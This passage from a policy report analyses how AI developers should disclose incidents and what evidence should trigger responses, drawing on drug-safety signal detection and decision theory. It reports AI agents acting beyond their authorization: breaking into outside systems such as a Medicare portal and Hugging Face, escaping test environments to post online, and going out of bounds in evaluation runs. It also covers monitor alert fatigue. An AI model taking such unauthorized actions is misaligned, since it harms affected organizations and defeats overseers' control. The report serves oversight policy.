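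OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to documents it had already published. Casar listed what was missing, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and how often in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authorized limits. A footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. OpenAI's security team had documented the June break-in at the Medicare portal at least 19 days before the reply.

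*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says Anthropic did little better than OpenAI, leaving most of the questions without a full answer and not releasing its logs. Casar gave both companies until 15 September. A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so a company can decide how much to answer. A committee can issue subpoenas, but Casar's party did not control the House.

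On 9 September another letter, from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), questioned the terms of the outside review and cited the nearly 20,000 wiki posts that researchers had since found. At a Senate hearing later that month, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause.

State attorneys general can compel a company to hand over evidence. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it, according to The Next Web. These inquiries and Alabama's subpoena are the most likely to produce internal messages from May and June, which could show who knew about the agents' behavior. Such investigations often take years.

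After the visa applications became known, the White House AI task force, which President Trump had created on 4 October, told companies to disclose unauthorized behavior by their agents immediately and to cooperate with law enforcement. It called this "not optional". The demand covers far more incidents than the state laws do, because it applies whether or not they cause harm. But Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand.

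The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Australia's government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

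By early December, these efforts had led to no publicly known fine, and the logs Casar had asked for had not been released. The most informative result was the set of documents tabled in Australia, which came from the government's own files. They show more about when officials learned of the break-in than about why OpenAI took so long to tell them.

### The case against wide disclosure duties

Companies have reasons to resist a duty to publish every unauthorized action, and some of them are good.

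A public report can be used against the company that writes it. McGregor saw this as the main reason companies had not contributed to his incident database. The danger became more concrete in 2026, when Blumenthal's letter raised the possibility of a federal crime and the states demanded evidence, which suggests that lawsuits may follow. A company's lawyers will then advise it to write as little as possible, so a broad duty to report could produce many reports with little useful detail. Confidential reports reduce this problem, which may be why the existing laws use them. But they also leave the public dependent on the regulator's judgment, and volunteers have to rediscover what an agency already knows.

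Security is a better reason to delay a public announcement than to keep quiet altogether. If OpenAI had published the flaw in the Medicare portal on the day it found the break-in, criminals could have used it before Services Australia repaired it. Australian officials worried that the company might announce the break-in before they were ready. The flaw used in the RubyGems attack stayed open for more than two months afterwards. But the same concern is a reason to tell the system's owner at once, because only the owner can fix the flaw. OpenAI could have kept the flaw from the public without waiting 29 days to tell Services Australia.

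Agencies could also receive too many reports to find the serious ones quickly. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If only one run in a million contained something an agent was not supposed to do, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them about harmless actions such as a test edit on a wiki's practice page. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open one important email and nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office.

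That is a strong objection to sending regulators a separate report on every odd action. It does not excuse OpenAI's silence in the cases it knew about, because a company that has already identified the affected organization can write to it directly. Google said nothing publicly about its model's three break-ins until journalists asked, on the grounds that the model had done no harm and had stopped. If developers didn't have to report such cases, regulators would receive fewer reports, but they would never hear about near misses, and the developer alone would judge whether there had been any harm.

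## What evidence should be enough to treat a risk as present

A developer that finds a strange event in its logs usually has to respond before anyone knows exactly what happened. A risk becomes present when it first occurs unprompted, so the developer has to judge whether the event was such an occurrence, and then decide how much to do about it. A company that treats these as a single decision may refuse to call a risk present because it assumes it would then have to halt a whole program.

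### How much each kind of evidence should count

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. If a monitor raises an alarm in 80% of real escapes from a test environment and in 4% of harmless runs, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 20. If it raises an alarm in 80% of both, the ratio is 1 and an alarm is no evidence of an escape.

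The table runs from the kind of evidence that should usually move belief least to the kind that should move it most.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What can discredit it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | There is a reason to expect the hazard | A false premise, or a record of similar arguments that failed |
| Contrived demonstration | The behavior is possible | Researchers tried many scenarios and reported the one that worked, or the model treated the scenario as fiction |
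| Unprompted behavior in testing | The behavior occurs when nobody is trying to produce it | A faulty test or false instructions, which ordinary use may lack |
| Near miss in use | The behavior occurs under ordinary conditions | A person may have directed it, or harm may never have been close |
| Confirmed harm | The hazard can get past the safeguards | The harm might have happened anyway |
| Recurrence across organizations | The problem is not peculiar to one company | The cases share a cause, or are reports of the same event |

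A conclusion can be wrong even when several arguments support it. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that in 1976, three widely held theories about flu cycles led American officials to expect a deadly epidemic the following winter, but it never came.

A demonstration can be sound and still not apply outside the setting it tested. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists now generally agree that it does not have this effect in people. Selective reporting can also mislead. Suppose researchers try 50 scenarios on an AI model, and each has a 5% chance of producing bad behavior for reasons unrelated to the hazard. There is a 92% chance that at least one scenario will produce it, so a paper describing only that scenario would provide almost no evidence of the hazard.

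Confirmed harm is most convincing as evidence when researchers can compare people who were exposed with people who were not. After the American government began vaccinating against an expected flu epidemic, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Without the rate among unvaccinated people, researchers could not have ruled out coincidence. A well-documented near miss can therefore be better evidence than a serious harm whose cause is unclear.

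Public attention is a poor guide to the strength of evidence. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several earlier warnings that drew little reaction compared with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported deep in a 244-page document that Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, though nobody had told it to post. Digital Spirits suspects that the July break-ins got more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed the importance of the incidents.

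An organization has to specify a hazard before it can rank the evidence for it, but this list mixes two hazards, people misusing AI and models attacking on their own. The theft in Mexico is confirmed harm from misuse, but only weak evidence that models will attack anyone on their own. The April escape is much better evidence of that, although it did far less damage.

### When acting is worth the cost

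A simple rule connects the evidence to a decision. Acting has a cost, *C*, whether or not the hazard is present. If the hazard is present, acting averts a loss, *L*. If the probability that it is present is *p*, acting averts an average loss of *p* × *L*, which is worth the cost when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose an action costs $1 million and would avert a loss of $10 million. The threshold is then 10%. Before any new evidence, staff think there is a 2% chance that the hazard is present, so they should not act. Then they get evidence that is 20 times likelier if the hazard is present. To update the probability, they multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

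2 : 98 × 20 = 40 : 98

40 / (40 + 98) ≈ 29%

This is well above the 10% threshold. Acting now costs $1 million and averts an average of $2.9 million in losses. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 would have been enough to reach the threshold.

The decision to act depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at 0.2% would reach only about 4% on the same evidence and would not act. Two people can therefore agree about what a log shows but disagree about what to do, because one of them found the earlier arguments more convincing.

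The rule also explains why a cheap step needs less evidence than an expensive one. The costs below are invented.

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the hazard is present | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one run for a day | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Halt a program | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |

If the probability that the risk is present is 29%, the company should pause the run but not halt the program. It should be willing to pause even at 0.5%, although 199 of every 200 such pauses would be unnecessary. By this reasoning, OpenAI's on-call staff needed very little evidence on 27 June 2026 to stop a run whose results were already unreliable.

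Halting a program does not always require more evidence than pausing one run. If the halt costs $5 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, the probability needed to justify it is 5%. But its benefit should include only losses that the pause would not avert. If the pause already prevents $9 million of a $10 million loss, the halt would prevent at most another $1 million, so it would not be worth $5 million at any probability.

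A scientist can wait for more data before accepting a causal link, but when a manager waits, the run continues, so waiting is itself a decision. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that an exposure causes harm. That standard may be right for publishing in a journal, but it is far too high for deciding whether to pause a run for one day.

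### Reports that share a cause

How much a second report raises the probability depends on how much evidence it adds to the first. If it is independent of the first and just as strong, staff can multiply the odds by 20 again, which raises the probability from 29% to 89%. If it merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 29%. If, given the first report, the second is only twice as likely when the hazard is present as when it is absent, the probability rises to 45%. Staff who count a repeated story as independent evidence may therefore halt a program based on one event.

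This mistake can occur on a huge scale when software does the estimating. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many cases in the AI Incident Database involved chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The estimates were two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two general entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, including one from OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

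Whether reports are independent also depends on the question they are used to answer. The break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models all happened in Irregular's tests, so they count as little more than one report about how often test environments are badly isolated. They are stronger evidence of what models do once isolation fails, because the three companies trained their models separately. The cases are still not fully independent, since developers use similar training methods and Irregular gave the models similar tasks.

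### How drug regulators look for a signal

Drug regulators have long had to decide when scattered reports of suspected side effects deserve attention, without knowing what share of cases doctors and others report. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) described a method for finding possible dangers in Britain's database of such reports.

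The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction with the same share for other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The chi-squared value measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. If they are unrelated, a value of 4 or more occurs by chance just under 5% of the time.

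Here is an invented example for a new drug and liver injury:

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| Other drugs | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

Liver injury makes up 4% of the reports on the new drug and 1% of the reports on the others, so the ratio is 4. For the chi-squared value, call the four inner cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading across each row, and the total number of reports *N*. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a rare reaction to psychiatric drugs, uses this formula, which includes a correction for small numbers:

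χ² = *N*(|*ad* − *bc*| − *N*/2)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

The result is about 14.1. The drug meets all three criteria, so regulators have a signal. This gives them reason to investigate but does not show that the drug damages the liver.

Most signals are not new dangers. Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs with many reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, which suggests that the method can detect real ones. Another 13% probably came from the patients' disease, and 17%, or about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. Counts of delusions among chatbot users could similarly include many cases that came from the users' illness rather than the chatbot.

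Anyone who checks thousands of drug-reaction combinations will also find some signals by chance. The antibiotic study *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* therefore keeps the three criteria and adds a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

### Whether AI reports could support the same test

The method is attractive for AI because it does not require the number of users, which outsiders seldom know. But it requires many reports about named products, sorted into consistent categories. The public incident databases do not provide these reports. They rely mostly on news coverage of very different events.

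Duplicates can create a false signal. If the eight liver reports in the example described only two patients, each reported four times, the drug would have two cases among 194 reports. The ratio would fall to about 1.03, and the signal would disappear. The OECD's monitor has many duplicates of this kind.

Many unrelated complaints can hide a real signal. If people sent in 600 extra reports about headaches from the new drug, liver injury would fall from 4% to 1% of its reports, even though the drug would be just as dangerous. An AI company could see the same effect after an unpopular price increase if it put all complaints in one database.

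*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for developers and users to report harmful events after a product's release, and calls it "a critical first step" toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) present a method that could be used in such a system if each database covered one product. It looks for groups of people who make up a larger share of the reports than of the product's users.

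Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but file 17.5% of the reports of harm, which is 1.75 times their share of users. They might suffer more harm, or they might just report it more readily. If their number of reports per case of harm is at most 1.25 times the average, their risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. To make this estimate, the company would have to know its users' ages and have some basis for the figure of 1.25, which could quickly become wrong if, for example, a television program about teenagers and chatbots changed how often they report harm.

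Dai and colleagues' test also lets staff check the results after every report without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary test, someone who checks often enough will eventually see a positive result by chance. On data about vaccines and mortgages, the method found groups that earlier researchers had identified, using only a fraction of the reports. That is encouraging, but those fields have far better data than AI does.

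Developers and evaluators can get better evidence from their own tests because they know how many runs took place. At the AI Security Institute in July, agents went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5 and in 1 of 79 runs of the other six models. The rate for Mythos 5 was 16.5 times as high, with a chi-squared value of about 11.8, which easily passes the drug regulators' test. This is a good reason to examine Mythos 5, but because the runs all came from one evaluation, it is poor evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

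Even good reporting may not provide enough evidence about attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether AI-related cyberattacks were becoming more dangerous per attempt, because attackers do not disclose failed attempts.

### Escalating before anyone confirms harm

Counting cases works only if the first few are tolerable. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined when authorities should act sooner. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

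1. whether AI helped cause the event;
2. whether it falls under an exclusion, such as one for military uses;
3. whether it is so dangerous that authorities should escalate it at once, as when a developer loses control of a model;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. what harm it has done and how severe the harm is;
6. whether containing it requires several countries;
7. whether it does irreversible harm across borders;
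8. whether it is a near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere.

When applied to ten incidents, the criteria called for escalation in five, a lower-level alert in two, and no international response in three. One alert concerned an agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. The other concerned a database that an AI agent platform had left open, where researchers obtained 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. Little harm had occurred, but a criminal could have caused a great deal.

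The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. They were harder to apply to chatbots and mental health, and to thousands of people using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without consent. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases by treating many small harms as one incident, but neither reached the required severity, level 4 of 5, in any single category of harm. Another team using the same criteria might have decided differently.

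Their main criticism of existing law is that most of its reporting triggers require confirmed harm. The exceptions are California's clause on models that deceive their developers and, in part, the European rule on violations of fundamental rights. A developer may see its model help someone make a weapon but never learn what that person did next, so an event that should trigger a report could occur without anyone being able to confirm the harm.

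Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions that together justify acting before harm:

- there is little time to intervene;
- without action, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable;
- no single organization can see both the danger and the harm that results.

Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. That rule fits the *C* / *L* ratio because a confirmed case is unmistakable, reporting it takes little effort, and an epidemic would be catastrophic. Few AI events are as easy to identify. For example, an engineer who sees an agent using the internet may need hours to find out whether someone gave it permission.

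The second condition is stricter than the decision rule, because a 5% chance of catastrophe can easily justify a pause even though it is not a high probability. The conditions make more sense for responses that take substantial resources than for those that take few.

Gomez and colleagues recommend a method from finance for harms that never stop completely. Banks expect some fraud and respond when losses rise above a set tolerance. An AI company could similarly measure how many users show signs of a crisis each week and investigate a sudden rise. This avoids a permanent alarm, but it treats the existing level as normal, as NASA did with tile damage. The company therefore needs to justify its tolerance by something other than the previous year's number of cases.

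The study covers only ten incidents, and its authors chose the incidents and designed the criteria. It also assesses the law as of April 2026, before the public knew of the break-ins by models being tested.

### What false alarms cost

Acting on weaker evidence will produce more false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common these are in public health and environmental regulation. They collected 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation, and counted a case as a false alarm only if the suspected risk had actually been regulated and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that it did not exist.

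| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could have created another one | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives Hansen and Tickner identified were saccharin, the 1976 flu program, limits on irradiating food, and extra corn planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did less damage than expected. They conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

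The numbers support the weaker conclusion that critics often called a regulation unnecessary when the risk was real or unsettled. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, as many as 36 of the 88 cases, or 41%, could be false positives. The 88 also include only cases that someone complained about, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all precautionary rules were mistakes.

The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, objects to the definition in a commentary on Cambridge Network because a scare that leads to no regulation can still do harm. For example, British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of a supposed link to autism. The group wrongly claims that Hansen and Tickner consider that link an open question, when they list it as an alarm that led to no regulation. Its main point is still good and applies to AI, where a company's announcement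 can frighten people or change the market without any new law.

The 1976 flu program is the best test of the decision rule because it was a false alarm that did damage. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, the program was worthwhile at any probability of an epidemic above 3.5%, or above 7% if it would have prevented only half the loss. Officials knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic, which suggested a probability well above 7%. The experts Ford consulted voted unanimously to go ahead, and many of them saw little risk in doing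 so.

About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the program in December. By then the government had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. It later paid $83 million to people who had sued. Adding that to the direct spending of at least $124 million raises the threshold to about 5%, without assigning a dollar value to the deaths. So the decision in March was defensible even though it turned out to be unnecessary, and Hansen and Tickner largely agree.

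The decisions that followed are harder to defend. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. Both results should have lowered officials' estimate of the probability of a deadly epidemic, but the program went ahead. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought that distributing it would then take too long, and they may have been right. But storing the vaccine would have let them wait for more evidence before giving injections that could not be undone.

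False alarms can also make the next warning less effective, an effect that is easy to leave out of *C*. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as AI systems and their monitors multiply, it may become harder to keep monitoring sensitive without overwhelming the people who check the alerts. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. Staff receive about 109 alerts, of which about 8% are real. An 8% chance of danger is more than enough to justify a one-day pause. But if staff start dismissing half of all alerts after a hundred false alarms, they will act on only four or five of the nine real ones.

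Organizations can lose credibility in the same way. Suppose a company declares a danger in 90% of the cases where one exists and in 10% of the cases where none does. Its declaration has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 16%. If the company becomes less careful and declares a danger in 30% of the harmless cases, the ratio drops to 3 and the probability rises to only about 6%. A regulator with a 10% threshold should act on the company's warning in the first case but not in the second.

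This is a good argument against overstating the evidence, but a company can still speak early if it says what it suspects and how sure it is. OpenAI did this when it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, and its announcement would still have been true if Astra had turned out not to be.

### Possible triggers

The triggers below combine the drug-safety criteria, the escalation study, the decision rule and the cases of 2026. No law or company has adopted them as a set.

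| Response | Possible trigger | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and reversible** | | |
| Pause one run | One credible sign that a model has crossed a boundary, such as unexpected internet access | Hacking tests cause many harmless alarms, and staff may learn to ignore them |
| Search old records | One confirmed case at any organization with a similar setup | Each discovery can create legal trouble, so the companies that search hardest suffer most |
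| Review a product | Three separate cases, at least twice the share found for similar products, and a chi-squared value of 4 or more | Three people may come to harm first, and publicity can produce the numbers |
| **Large** | | |
| Treat the risk as present, with the duties that follow | One confirmed occurrence that nobody prompted | The company usually does the confirming and can take as long as it likes |
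| Halt a program or withdraw a product | A probability above *C* / *L*, counting only losses that cheaper steps would not avert | Nobody can estimate the loss well, and the company can choose figures that favor continuing |
| Halt before any confirmed harm | Gomez and colleagues' three conditions | By the time anyone can show that severe harm is highly probable, it may be too late to prevent it |

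A company could answer the objection to pausing by recording every alert and its outcome. If only one alert in a thousand proves real, staff can improve the monitor or openly raise the threshold rather than quietly ignore it. The three-case rule should never apply to harms such as a biological attack, where a single case could be catastrophic.

Delay in confirming an event is also fairly easy to prevent. A company could commit to treating a risk as present after, say, 14 days unless its checks have shown that someone directed the behavior or that the record was wrong. It could reverse the decision later if the evidence changed. Fourteen days is arbitrary, but without a deadline, a company that dislikes the answer can keep investigating indefinitely.

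The objection to the rule for large halts is much harder to answer. The company bears most of *C*, while much of *L* may fall on people outside it, so it has a reason to overestimate *C* and underestimate *L*. A regulator could set the value of *L* in advance for different kinds of failure, which would at least keep the company from choosing it during a crisis. But the regulator would have few past cases to work from, and the company would still hold most of the evidence about *p*.
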